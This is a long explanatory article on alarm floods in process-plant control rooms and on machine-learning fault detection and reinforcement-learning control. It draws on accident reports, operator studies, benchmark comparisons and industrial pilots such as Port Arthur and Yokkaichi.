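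Nobody appears to have published a comparable survey in 2025 or 2026, perhaps partly because of how companies keep their records. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study of how operators respond to alarms, describes a gas company whose recording methods made its data hard to analyse. Even a low average would not settle the matter, since operators of highly automated plants can also have the opposite problem, long periods of passive monitoring.

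A more recent accident shows how an acceptable average alarm rate can hide a flood of alarms. On 20 September 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. After a series of upsets, naphtha, a flammable liquid, had overflowed from one vessel to another and into a drum meant for fuel gas. The brothers drained the drum to the ground, and the vapour caught fire. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) counted 3,712 alarms in the nearly 12 hours before the fire (*U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*). The average was about 50 every ten minutes, and AIHA (2024), an association of workplace-health specialists, gives the peak as 281.

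Yet the console had met the ISA-18.2 targets in most months of 2022. This was possible because the standard averages alarms over at least 30 days, according to CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024). The 1 per cent of time allowed for floods comes to 7.2 hours a month, and a single operator could face all of it on one shift. The board asked the International Society of Automation to add limits for individual floods. CSB reports that the refinery's new owner now measures floods every day and reviews each case in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

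### Timing the operators

The limits began as recommendations without much experimental support, so the Center for Operator Performance, Strobhar's research group, commissioned Louisiana State University to test how many alarms people can answer. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room operators* (Uhack, 2010) reports the first experiment. The 39 volunteers, all engineering and construction-management students, each worked through ten scenarios on a pipeline simulator, at rates of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 alarms in ten minutes. The screen listed the alarms by time in half of the scenarios and grouped them by priority in the other half.

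The students answered alarms equally fast at every rate up to ten. At 20 they were significantly slower, though the slowdown was smaller when the screen grouped the alarms by priority. The journal version (2015) recommends no more than one alarm a minute. But the students had no experience of the job and only ten minutes at each rate. Also, a third of their alarms were high priority, far more than a well-designed system would produce.

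The second experiment, Buddaraju's *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (2011), was more realistic. It tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators in one-hour simulations, at 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms in ten minutes. This time only 5% of the alarms were high priority and 80% were low. Strobhar and Craig Harvey, one of the university's researchers, summarised the results in *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* (Chemical Processing). The operators took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, when a queue began to form. They kept up with high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on the rest.

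The size of the queue follows from the two rates. If each alarm takes s seconds and A alarms arrive in ten minutes, the number left over is

A − 600/s = 30 − 600/26 ≈ 7

After an hour at this rate, about 41 alarms would be waiting. The calculation assumes that the operator handles one alarm at a time and does nothing else. An operator who recognises that five alarms have the same cause can deal with them together, and would have fewer waiting. But real alarms come in bursts, so a queue can form even when the average rate is below the limit.

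At 26 seconds per alarm, the two operators at Milford Haven could have cleared about 51 of their 275 alarms in 11 minutes. Experience would not have let them clear the rest. When professionals repeated part of the students' test, they were no faster than the students at ten alarms in ten minutes and about twice as fast at 20.

Another estimate puts the limit lower. Reising and Montgomery describe an analysis of video recordings of operators handling upsets in realistic simulator training, where an alarm took about 49 seconds on average. They also apply a rule from workload research that people should be busy for no more than 80% of the time available. This gives

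0.8 × 600 / 49 ≈ 10 alarms in ten minutes

which is the EEMUA limit. With the pipeline operators' 26 seconds, the same rule would allow about 18. The difference probably reflects the tasks, because the university's researchers deliberately left out the monitoring, telephone calls and paperwork that occupy an operator in a real control room. Strobhar and Harvey regard the EEMUA and ISA figures as conservative, but they warn that an alarm limit means little unless it specifies how much other work the operator has. On this evidence, an experienced person can answer somewhere between 10 and 25 alarms in ten minutes, depending on the job.

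### A flood of 110 alarms

Both experiments stopped well below the rates that real plants reach. The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium tested higher rates in 2007 and 2008, with 45 console operators from four plants at Sasol's synthetic-fuel site in Secunda, South Africa. Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* describes six simulated floods of eight to ten minutes each, with an average of 110 alarms in ten minutes and a maximum of 316. The operators had to say where in the plant the problem was, which alarms were important and what condition had caused them, but they did not have to answer every alarm.

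Each operator used the usual scrolling list and two new displays that sorted the alarms by area of the plant. During an alarm flood, entries scroll off the list faster than a person can read them. The researchers taught all the operators to pick the area that needs attention, show only its alarms, look for a pattern, and then acknowledge them as a group. Operators who followed this method understood more of what was happening, whichever display they had. They did best when they combined it with a display that arranged each area's alarms along a timeline.

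Many of the operators still went back to their old habits. Some thought they had done better that way, because they had noticed fewer alarms and, with no feedback on their scores, did not know what they had missed. An operator's impression of coping is therefore poor evidence that a control room works.

The scenarios averaged 110 alarms, but only 30 were different and the other 80 or so were repeats. An operator who saw each alarm once would have faced 30 in ten minutes, about the rate at which the pipeline operators began to fall behind. That load is heavy but far from impossible. Employees of Sasol and Honeywell wrote the article with consultants. They had an interest in a good result for the timeline display, which Honeywell went on to sell, but the finding about repeats does not depend on how well the display performed.

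### Alarms that nobody needs

The count of 275 alarms at Milford Haven depends heavily on how engineers set up the control system, so it does not measure how much a person would have had to understand. Modern control systems make it easy to add an alarm to any measurement, and designers may do so without asking what the operator should do when it sounds.

*Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (International Association of Oil & Gas Producers, 2024) lists the usual kinds of needless alarm. "Chattering" alarms repeat because a reading hovers around its limit. Several sensors may raise alarms for the same condition, or one measurement may raise several alarms as it crosses successive limits. Other alarms only report that a pump has started or stopped, or follow automatically from a failure that has already set off its own alarm. *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control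 Rooms* (Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues, 2022) cites observations at nuclear plants in which more than half of the alarms were redundant.

Simple settings can stop many of these alarms. If a high-temperature alarm is set at 80 °C and the reading wavers between 79.9 and 80.1, the alarm will sound every time the reading rises past 80. A deadband of two degrees prevents this by keeping the alarm from clearing, and so from sounding again, until the temperature has fallen to 78. With a time delay, the alarm sounds only if the reading stays above the limit for, say, 30 seconds. An operator can also "shelve" an alarm, which silences it for a fixed period, but this can be dangerous. At Toledo, an operator shelved two high-level alarms on a tower that was filling with naphtha.

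In the 75 minutes before the Toledo fire, the console sounded 765 alarms from 203 sources, and just six of those sources produced 47% of the total. One of the six sounded 22 times in one minute. It reported a high flow into the fuel-gas drum, which was a clue to where the naphtha was coming from, but the CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. The board judged that fuller use of deadbands and delays would have made the alarm flood more manageable, and that the operators could then have prevented or stopped the flow.

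Needless alarms can also lead people to ignore useful ones. At a gas well in Oklahoma in 2018, both the day and night drillers switched off the whole alarm system before a blowout. IOGP notes that the system would have sounded many unimportant alarms in the preceding 14 hours, which is probably why they switched it off. Switching on every alarm would not have helped much, since the CSB concluded that most of them would have been unrelated to the blowout.

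Screens and procedures also add to the load. Afzal and colleagues studied the operators of Australia's electricity market during normal work and unexpected events. The operators' mental workload rose during unexpected events, partly because the events were difficult and partly because the operators had to look back and forth across seven screens and search for the right procedure among hundreds of Word documents.

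Better displays can greatly improve how operators run a plant. The refining magazine PTQ (2025) reproduces results from a study by Nova Chemicals and the consortium that compared traditional and improved displays. With the improved displays, operators dealt successfully with 96% of abnormal situations, up from 70%, and took 10.6 minutes instead of 18.1. They noticed the problem before any alarm sounded 48% of the time, compared with 10%. This is direct evidence that the results with traditional displays were not a human limit, because neither the people nor the plant had to change.

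### Cleaning up

In alarm rationalisation, engineers go through the alarms one by one, keep those that require an operator to act, and give each a limit, a priority and a written reason. It takes less work to list the ten most frequent alarms every month and fix them. Processing Magazine's *From alarm floods to actionable alerts* reports that plants with hundreds of thousands of alarms a month have traced most of them to a handful of chattering ones. Reising and Montgomery collected results from four sites.

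| Site | What the company did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Rationalised two newer units but not two similar older ones | The older units had up to seven times as many alarms on average |
| B | Reviewed its most frequent alarms once | Nearly 40% fewer alarms |
| C | Began tracking and fixing its most frequent alarms routinely | About 75% fewer alarms in six months |
| D | Rationalised its alarms, then fixed the most frequent every month | About 94% fewer alarms by the third year |

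Site D achieved its result without reducing the total number of alarms in the system, which rose by nearly 20% and later by another 15% as the company added equipment. Site C had been rationalising for ten years and still had high alarm rates until it began tracking the alarms that contributed most. Companies volunteered these success stories, so a typical site may well do worse. But the consortium's wider data also linked more rationalisation to lower alarm rates. Rationalisation and four other factors together explained about half of the differences in alarm rates between consoles.

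This work doesn't need machine learning, but it takes engineers' time every year because faulty sensors and new equipment keep producing new alarms. A company that hasn't done it cannot tell whether its operators have reached a human limit or are struggling with bad alarm settings.

### The alarms that remain in a major upset

Clean-up has reduced floods less than it has reduced everyday alarms. At Site A, the older units had up to seven times as many alarms but only two to three times as many bursts of more than ten alarms in ten minutes. Site C still had high alarm rates after major upsets. An earlier consortium project, from 2006, concluded that better settings could make floods much smaller but could not make them manageable for people.

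The Toledo figures suggest why. If each of the 203 sources had sounded only once in those 75 minutes, the console would still have received 27 alarms every ten minutes. More than one operator was working there, so each might have been able to handle their share. But the rate would still have met the usual definition of a flood, and some alarms would have needed more than 26 seconds of thought.

To go further, the control system has to change its alarms as the state of the plant changes. When a compressor trips, for example, low flow and low pressure downstream are expected, so the system can suppress those alarms for a while or replace them with one. ISA-18.2 already describes such methods, which can run on ordinary programmed rules. The Toledo refinery used some of them before the fire, but not enough to prevent the flood of alarms. Its new policy permits suppression after a trip only where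 hiding the alarms cannot lead to a hazard.

That condition is hard to meet in the cases that matter most. An engineer can write a rule for a compressor trip because the consequences are known. But if a valve sticks at the same time, low flow downstream may be a sign of the stuck valve, and the rule would hide that sign.

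## How machine learning detects faults

An engineer has to foresee a fault to write an alarm rule for it. A machine-learning monitor instead learns how the plant's readings behave during normal operation and raises an alert when they deviate. It could detect that the flow through a valve no longer matches the valve's signal, even if nobody had thought of that valve sticking. But the alert shows only that something is unusual. Someone still has to find the cause and choose a response, and a tool that detects faults well may be poor at both tasks.

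### Two numbers for a whole plant

The simplest widely used monitor relies on principal component analysis, which reduces many measurements to a few patterns. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, dates the procedure to the early 1990s and notes that plants still use it. The engineer picks a period of normal operation, subtracts each measurement's average and divides by its standard deviation, which puts temperatures and flows on the same scale. The analysis then finds the patterns and the variance, λ, of each one. For every new set of scaled readings, z, the monitor works out the strength, t, of each of the k patterns it has kept, and calculates two statistics:

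T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + tₖ²/λₖ

Q = Σ(z − ẑ)²

Here ẑ is the readings that the patterns alone would produce, and the sum runs over all the measurements. Hotelling's T² measures how far the plant's readings have moved along their familiar patterns, while Q, the squared prediction error, measures the variation those patterns cannot explain. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) treats a high Q as the sign of a new kind of event that breaks the usual correlations.

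Suppose the flow meters at each end of the pipe both average 100 tonnes an hour, with a standard deviation of 4 and a correlation of 0.9. The main pattern is that both rise and fall together. It is measured by t = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, which has a variance of 1.9. The remaining variance, 0.1, comes from differences between the meters. If the data follow a bell curve and the training period was long, 1% of normal readings will have a T² above 6.6 and 1% will have a Q above 0.66.

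| Meter readings (tonnes an hour) | T² (limit 6.6) | Q (limit 0.66) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 and 104 | 1.1 | 0 | Normal |
| 112 and 112 | 9.5 | 0 | Unusually high flow, but the meters agree |
| 104 and 96 | 0 | 2.0 | Normal flow, but the meters disagree |

The limits depend on how much normal data the engineer has. For r patterns and n training readings, *Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* (2012) gives a formula equivalent to

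T² limit = r(n² − 1) / (n(n − r)) × F

where F comes from a standard statistical table. With only 30 training readings, the limit in the example would rise from 6.6 to about 7.9.

An engineer can also split Q into each measurement's contribution. In the example, the two meters contribute exactly 1 each. These contributions point to the right pipe but not to the cause.

The choice of inputs also affects which faults a monitor can detect. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) gave their monitor 34 measurements from a simulated plant and the outputs of eight controllers, and 23 patterns captured 95.6% of the variation. The controller outputs let a monitor detect faults that a control loop hides, such as a dirty cooler.

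The training period matters just as much, because the monitor treats whatever happened then as normal. A monitor trained on the weeks before the Three Mile Island accident would have treated the hot pipe below the leaking relief valve as normal, just as the operators did.

### Rebuilding and forecasting the readings

Principal component analysis finds straight-line relationships, but many relationships in a plant are curved. For example, doubling a valve's opening rarely doubles the flow. Neural networks can fit such curves. One common type, the autoencoder, compresses the readings in a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs them. Engineers train it only on normal operation, so its reconstruction error usually grows when a fault changes the relationships among the readings. The score is the same sum as Q, with the network's output in place of ẑ.

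Other networks forecast the next readings from recent ones and score how far the actual readings differ from the forecast. They can catch a temperature that is well inside its normal range but rising when it should be falling. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) tests 26 deep-learning detectors, including eight that rebuild the readings and five that forecast them. Most of the others also rebuild the readings in some way, or estimate how probable the readings are.

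Engineers still have to choose the limit, often by scoring the training data and setting the limit at a high percentile of those scores. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (Wen and Chen, 2026) used the 95th percentile, so 5% of the training readings exceeded the limit.

Wen and Chen tested time-series foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on recordings from many fields. Such a model might let a company skip most of the training on data from its own plant. They compared unmodified versions of MOMENT, Chronos and TimesFM 2.5 with small models fitted to the task. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

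On data from simulated jet engines nearing failure, a small autoencoder scored 0.957, while MOMENT, whose file was 10,000 times larger, scored 0.731. On sound recordings of pumps, an older statistical method scored 0.69 and MOMENT 0.55. On electricity meters in buildings, TimesFM made the most accurate forecasts and scored 0.724 at detecting artificial faults, against 0.704 for the best fitted model. But every model did badly on readings that were stuck or flat, which are common instrument faults.

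None of the three tasks involved a chemical plant, and retraining the large models might have changed the ranking. But these results give a company no reason to expect that a foundation model used without retraining will beat a small model trained on local data.

Forecasting models also need a limit that suits the plant. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) builds on conformal prediction, which ranks each new forecast error among errors from normal operation. If m of n past errors are at least as large as the new one, the basic method gives it the value

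p = (m + 1) / (n + 1)

An error larger than all 99 past errors gets a p-value of 0.01. This method doesn't assume that errors follow a bell curve, but it assumes that old and new errors are interchangeable, which is doubtful in a plant that changes. The paper therefore uses a version that weights the past errors.

### Naming the cause

A model usually needs labelled examples of each fault to identify the cause of a problem. Simulators can supply any number of them. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) reports that two methods that combine many decision trees identified 91% and 93% of faults in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant that is the field's standard test. A neural network that reads each sequence of measurements forwards and backwards identified 99%.

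Accuracy falls when the plant runs in a mode the model was not trained on. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) uses Tennessee Eastman data with 28 faults and six operating modes. A classifier that was not adapted to the new mode was right 79% of the time on average, but only 67% in the hardest mode. One adaptation method raised the average to just under 85%.

The speed of a diagnosis can matter as much as its accuracy. *LaplaceDiag* (2026) looks for changes in the effect that each valve has on the process. It picked the right valve in 248 of 249 tests of one Tennessee Eastman fault and in all 249 of another. Each set of tests ran three versions of the model on the same 83 recordings. Each estimate uses 19.2 hours of data, which could be fast enough for a fault that the controls are compensating for, but Alhazmi's feed disturbance shut down the same simulated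 plant in about six hours.

Large language models are weaker at this task than a purpose-built classifier. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, gave seven of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, numerical summaries of 150 Tennessee Eastman runs and a list of six possible conditions. They averaged 64.7% accuracy, while a simple statistical classifier reached 83.3%. Better classifiers were available, but Kim chose one that made enough mistakes to study. When the language models also saw the classifier's answer, their accuracy rose to 77.4%, still below the classifier's.

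Choosing the correct answer whenever either the classifier or the language model had it would have given 92.8% accuracy, so the language models were right in some cases where the classifier was wrong. However, they failed to correct their own mistakes more often than they adopted the classifier's. In 140 of the 295 cases where a language model was wrong and the classifier was right, the language model's final answer was still wrong. It replaced a correct answer with the classifier's wrong one in only 15 of 99 cases.

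Vyas and Mercangöz point out that the right response to a fault depends not only on a correct diagnosis but also on the state of the plant, the equipment available and the operating procedures. A failed pump may need only a switch to the standby pump, while a failing heat exchanger may mean cutting production.

### Why the benchmark flatters the detectors

Most published accuracy figures come from the Tennessee Eastman simulation. In *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (2023), Hartung and others compared 27 deep-learning detectors on it and suggested that such methods could help chemical processes run autonomously. Three years later, Hartung and colleagues ran 30 detectors on both the simulation and a real pilot plant at the Technical University of Munich's campus in Straubing. The pilot plant has two distillation columns and 34 sensors and actuators.

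They scored the detectors mainly by F1, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are right) and recall (the share of faults that the detector finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average F1 was 0.859 on the simulation and 0.532 on the pilot plant. No detector exceeded 0.718 on any of the three real datasets. Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues (2025) similarly report in *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* that methods with excellent results on Tennessee Eastman data gave "only very poor results" in preliminary tests on a laboratory plant.

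Hartung and colleagues attribute the drop to the nature of real faults. In the simulation, a fault typically arrives as a sudden step and lasts for the rest of the run. In the pilot plant, pipes clogged gradually, control loops hid much of the effect, and the sensors were five to 20 times noisier. The usual simulated data also cover only one operating point. The simulated test is so easy that an untrained neural network scored above 0.93 in a study they cite.

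Researchers can also make the test easier by leaving out hard faults. According to *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026), most studies exclude faults 3, 9 and 15 because researchers widely regard them as undetectable. Fault 15 in Downs and Vogel's list is an ordinary problem, a sticking cooling-water valve. With all 20 faults included, the paper's own detector had an average AUROC of about 0.77. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.896 on the same process, but F1 and AUROC measure different things, so the two scores are not comparable.

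F1 depends heavily on how common faults are. In the pilot plant's butanol test data, faults took up 41% of the time. A monitor that sounded an alert continuously would have a precision of 0.41 and a recall of 1, so the ordinary formula would give it

2 × 0.41 × 1 / 1.41 ≈ 0.58

The 30 detectors averaged 0.54 on those data. Hartung and colleagues used a stricter version of F1 that penalises one long alert covering several faults, so a continuous alert would have scored lower in their test than under standard F1. But a working plant is faulty far less than 41% of the time, so the same detectors would have much lower precision there.

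A fixed false-alarm rate avoids this problem. Blakely, a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory, compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on recordings from a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely added artificial disturbances to normal data to represent tampering rather than equipment faults, and set each detector's false-alarm rate at 0.1%. On the simulator, the classical statistical methods completely detected six of the seven disturbances. Detection rates on the real facility did not match those on the simulator, and neural networks had the lowest rates there. Detectors that did better on one process tended to do better on the other, so a simulator can help a company choose between methods even if it can't predict how often the chosen one will work.

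The two studies reached different results on neural networks. In Hartung's pilot plant, the best deep-learning methods had an average F1 of 0.624, against 0.562 for the best classical methods. Differences in the plants or the kinds of disturbance may explain this. Blakely expects neural networks to do better when a plant is changing state, but the sodium facility's labelled data contained no start-ups or shutdowns. Hartung and colleagues removed these periods from their data before the analysis, so neither study tests the detectors when process-safety incidents concentrate, as Alhazmi notes.

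Better data is slowly becoming available. Chemical companies have plenty of data but rarely publish it, so Arweiler and colleagues ran 119 experiments of their own, many with deliberate faults. Wagner, Hartung and colleagues (2025), in *NoBOOM*, released the first collection of labelled data from real chemical processes. It includes data from a running process at the chemical company BASF, although they could not share every detail. Severe failures will remain scarce in any such collection because they are rare in working plants and nobody can safely stage them in a pilot plant.

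### Fourteen false alerts a day

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low. But a monitor that checks the plant every minute makes 1,440 checks a day, so it will cross its limit in normal operation

0.01 × 1,440 = 14.4 times a day

At the 95th-percentile limit that Wen and Chen used, the figure would be 72. If a company installed a hundred monitors, one for each pump or column, a 1% false-alert rate would produce ten false alerts every ten minutes. That would bring the operator to the threshold of an alarm flood when nothing was wrong.

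One remedy is to wait for several violations in a row. Vyas and Mercangöz require three. If each reading were independent of the last, the chance of three consecutive false violations would be

0.01³ = 0.000001

and a monitor checking every minute would raise a false alert about once in two years. Plant readings are not independent, however. A large vessel warms and cools slowly, and a cold night affects the cooling water for hours. Once a healthy plant has drifted over a limit, it will probably still be over it a minute later.

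Suppose the monitor still exceeds its limit 1% of the time, but each false violation has a 50% chance of being followed by another. The 14.4 violations a day then come in about 7.2 runs. A quarter of these runs (0.5 × 0.5) reach a third reading, which leaves 1.8 false alerts a day. The table counts each run as one alert.

| Chance that another violation follows | Alerts a day, no waiting | Alerts a day, three in a row |
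|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent readings) | 14.3 | 0.0014 |
| 50% | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 1.2 |

At 90%, waiting for three violations removes less than a fifth of the alerts. An engineer who assumed that violations were independent would have predicted one false alert in two years, but the monitor would have produced more than one a day. It is safer to run the monitor on a long stretch of normal data that it was not trained on and count the false alerts.

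Waiting for three violations in a row also delays true alerts. If a weak fault pushes the score over the limit in 60% of readings, independently each time, the first violation comes after 1.7 minutes on average, while three in a row take about nine minutes. That delay hardly matters for a slowly clogging pipe, but it would use up most of a ten-minute warning.

False alerts are most troublesome when real faults are rare. If the plant has one real fault a month, and the monitor with 1.8 false alerts a day catches 90% of real faults, the operator receives 54 false alerts a month and, on average, 0.9 true ones. Only about one alert in 60 is real, and an operator who has checked dozens of false ones may not check the next one carefully.

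### Five warnings at Port Arthur

The best-documented early-warning pilot is at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant monitors a delayed coking unit, which heats heavy oil until it cracks into lighter products and solid coke. Dips in steam pressure can trip a compressor, which stops the unit and sends gas to the flare. With enough notice, operators can cut steam to less important equipment and keep the compressor running.

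Honeywell (2025) announced that its predictive AI system had forecast five potential events at TotalEnergies, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. Control Global's *Honeywell's predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025) reports that the events were dips in steam pressure and that the target was 10 to 15 minutes' warning. According to the article, the warnings prevented compressor shutdowns, but TotalEnergies wanted 15 to 25 minutes in future.

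In June 2026, Thomas Klein, a process control engineer at the refinery, gave a fuller account in Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026). He said that the warnings now came 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before, and that operators valued the tool and had acted on at least two of its warnings. Another model, which predicted the level in the coke drums, was right 75% of the time, but the site dropped it because the decision to switch drums also depended on factors the model did not include. A third model, which predicted when coke in the heater tubes would need removing, was also right about 75% of the time and matched the operators' experience well.

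Klein began as a sceptic about AI, and it counts in the pilot's favour that the site reported a model it had abandoned. But none of these accounts gives the number of steam dips that the system missed or the number of alerts with no dip afterwards. Five forecasts could be five out of five dips or five out of 20. They could have come with two false alerts or with 200. Even a perfect five out of five would be weak evidence, since a system that catches only 55% of dips has a 5% chance of catching five in a row:

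0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05

The percentages are hard to interpret for a similar reason. If an event follows only a quarter of the checks, a model that never predicts one is right 75% of the time. Klein also mentions an 85% gain in accuracy for the steam model, but the article doesn't give the accuracy before or after. The average warning time of 12 minutes may include some warnings that came too late to use.

Other announcements also omit error rates. Express Computer's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant to enhance industrial control room decision-making* names Chevron as another pilot customer and repeats the claim of five to ten minutes' warning. In September 2026 the software company ControlRooms said that its monitoring system was live at more than 30 plants and was filtering out false positives. Its announcement, published by Chemical Online as *ControlRooms Unveils First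 Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, mentions tens of millions of dollars in benefits but gives no rate of false alerts or missed events.

Companies could collect these figures fairly cheaply. A site could run the monitor for several months without showing its alerts to the operators, then compare the alerts with the plant's log of upsets. Because nobody would have acted on the warnings, the comparison would also show how many of the predicted events happened.

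## AI that directly controls running plants

At Port Arthur, the software warns an operator, who acts on the warning. A controller built by reinforcement learning moves the valves itself. A few companies now use such controllers in working plants, usually for jobs that operators used to do by hand. The best-documented one has controlled two valves on a distillation column in Japan since 2022.

### Learning to fill a tank

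*Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control* (Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes a test of the method on a water rig at Yokogawa's training centre. A pump lifts water into the highest of three tanks, and the water runs down through the second into the lowest. One valve sets the flow into the top tank. The aim was to keep the lowest tank 30% full, which is difficult by hand because a change at the valve takes time to reach the bottom.

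The designer first chooses the state, meaning the information the controller receives. On the rig it consisted of the three levels, two flows and the valve's position. The action was a change in the valve's opening every two seconds, by −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3 percentage points. The reward was a score for each step:

R = 0.1 × (30 − |L − 30|)

L is the level in the lowest tank, in per cent. A level of 30% gives 3 points, 20% gives 2, and an empty tank gives 0.

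Nobody programs in how the water flows. The controller tries moves and comes to prefer those that lead to a high total score. Later rewards have to count as well, since opening the valve earns nothing until the water arrives. The value V of a state s is therefore

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s, a) × [R + γV(s′)]

where P is the probability that action a leads to the next state s′, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

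Each practice run started with the lowest tank empty and lasted 200 moves. After 30 runs, about four hours in all, the controller had learned to open the valve fully at the start and begin closing it before the level reached 30%. The level settled within ±5% of the target in 82 seconds, while with a PID loop it overshot and took 208 seconds.

The PID loop held the level better afterwards, averaging 29.96% against 31.36% for the learned controller, which has no integral term to remove a lasting offset. The speed comparison was also rather biased toward the AI. The engineers tuned the PID loop with a 1942 rule that tends to produce overshoot, and the loop used only the lowest tank's level, while the AI had six readings.

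A first version of the AI read the sensors once per move instead of four times, and it never held the level steady. The level wandered by about 12 percentage points around an average of 26.56%. With four readings, the controller could presumably tell whether the level was rising or falling. The reward depended only on the level, so it would not have penalized the controller for wearing out the valve with constant movement.

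### How FKDPP learns from few trials

A company can empty a water tank 30 times to train a controller, but it cannot do the same with a distillation column. Engineers therefore train plant controllers on simulators and look for algorithms that need few trials. The rig used one such algorithm, Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, which Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed into FKDPP (the F stands for "factorial").

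Dynamic policy programming changes the controller's habits gradually. Each update weighs the expected gain in reward against the size of the change from the old policy, the rule that gives each action its probability in each state. In its general form the update is

π_new(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) × exp(η × Q(s, a))

Q is the estimated total reward from taking action a, and η limits how much one update can change the policy, so a few misleading trials can't overturn it. For example, if two actions are equally likely and one has a Q value 1 point higher, an update with η at 0.5 raises that action's probability to 62% and lowers the other's to 38%.

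The kernel measures how similar two states are, so the algorithm can estimate the value of a new state from similar ones in its training. This works well for states between familiar conditions, but much less well for states far outside them.

The factorial part of the algorithm deals with the number of possible actions. With five moves per valve, two valves have 25 combinations and ten have almost 10 million (5¹⁰). If the algorithm assigns a value to each move of each valve separately, it needs only 50 values for ten valves.

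*Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui et al., 2020) tested a close relative of FKDPP on a commercial simulator of a whole chemical plant. The algorithm learned a stable policy without a model of the process and increased production. It performed about as well as a state-of-the-art model-based controller, a much more demanding comparison than the one on the tank rig.

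Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of FKDPP's inventors, said in Hydrocarbon Processing's *AI’s use in chemical plant operations* that about 30 trials were enough because Yokogawa had built its knowledge of plant control into the algorithm. Supplying that knowledge takes work, and engineers also have to choose the learning algorithm's settings. In *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, Zhu, Takami and colleagues (2022) developed a version that keeps improving even when engineers choose those settings badly.

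### Compared with PID and predictive control

| | PID | Model predictive control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What engineers supply | Three constants for each loop | A model of the plant, targets and limits | A simulator and a reward |
| What happens at each step | A formula converts the error into an output | An optimiser searches for the best series of moves | The trained policy selects a move |
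| How it respects limits | Caps on the output, and overrides | The limits are part of the calculation | Penalties during training, and separate checks |
| Main weakness | Handles one quantity at a time | Depends on the model while running | Depends on what the training covered |

Yokogawa (2023) argued, when it launched a commercial version of FKDPP, that predictive control works poorly with nonlinear reactions and changes in machinery. But some predictive controllers use nonlinear models, and a policy trained on a simulator of the old machinery may also work poorly on the new machinery. Yokogawa also reported a furnace test in which the temperature settled in about 10 minutes with FKDPP, compared with about 30 with PID. The PID loop was only tuned automatically, and the test didn't include a predictive controller.

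Yokogawa's engineers build a simulator of the plant before they train FKDPP, the company's reinforcement learning algorithm. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* describes FKDPP as needing no predefined model, which is true of the algorithm but not of the projects. The simulator is used before FKDPP controls the plant, whereas predictive control uses its model while the plant runs. The main gain is speed, because FKDPP can act every 0.01 seconds, and predictive control might not be able to solve a large optimisation that quickly.

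The main drawback is how the controller handles limits. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) calls hard constraints a major challenge for reinforcement learning in process control. A designer can subtract points whenever the pressure is too high, but this discourages violations without preventing them. Some of the research listed in the *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) uses chance constraints, which require the controller to stay within a limit with a chosen probability. A probability of 99% in each hour would still allow an average of 8.4 hours with a violation over 840 hours.

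Engineers therefore also restrict the output from outside:

u = min(max(u_AI, u_min), u_max)

Keeping the valve within a permitted range does not guarantee that the plant stays within its own limits. Suppose the bottom of a column has 6 m³ of free space, and a permitted valve position lets in 2 m³ an hour more than flows out. The column will overfill after three hours, even though every command was allowed. The plant still needs a separate limit on the level, as well as interlocks, which are automatic rules that block or stop equipment when a condition is not met.

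A more cautious approach is to use reinforcement learning to tune the PID loops, which still control the valves. Engineers can inspect a PID loop's three constants far more easily than a learned policy. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (2025) reviews both this approach and direct control.

### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The column in Japan purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. It is at a plant in Yokkaichi that JSR owned until April 2022 and ENEOS Materials owns now. The column can use waste heat, but it also needs steam, which costs money. Two valves have to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa gives these purposes for the valves but does not name the streams they control.

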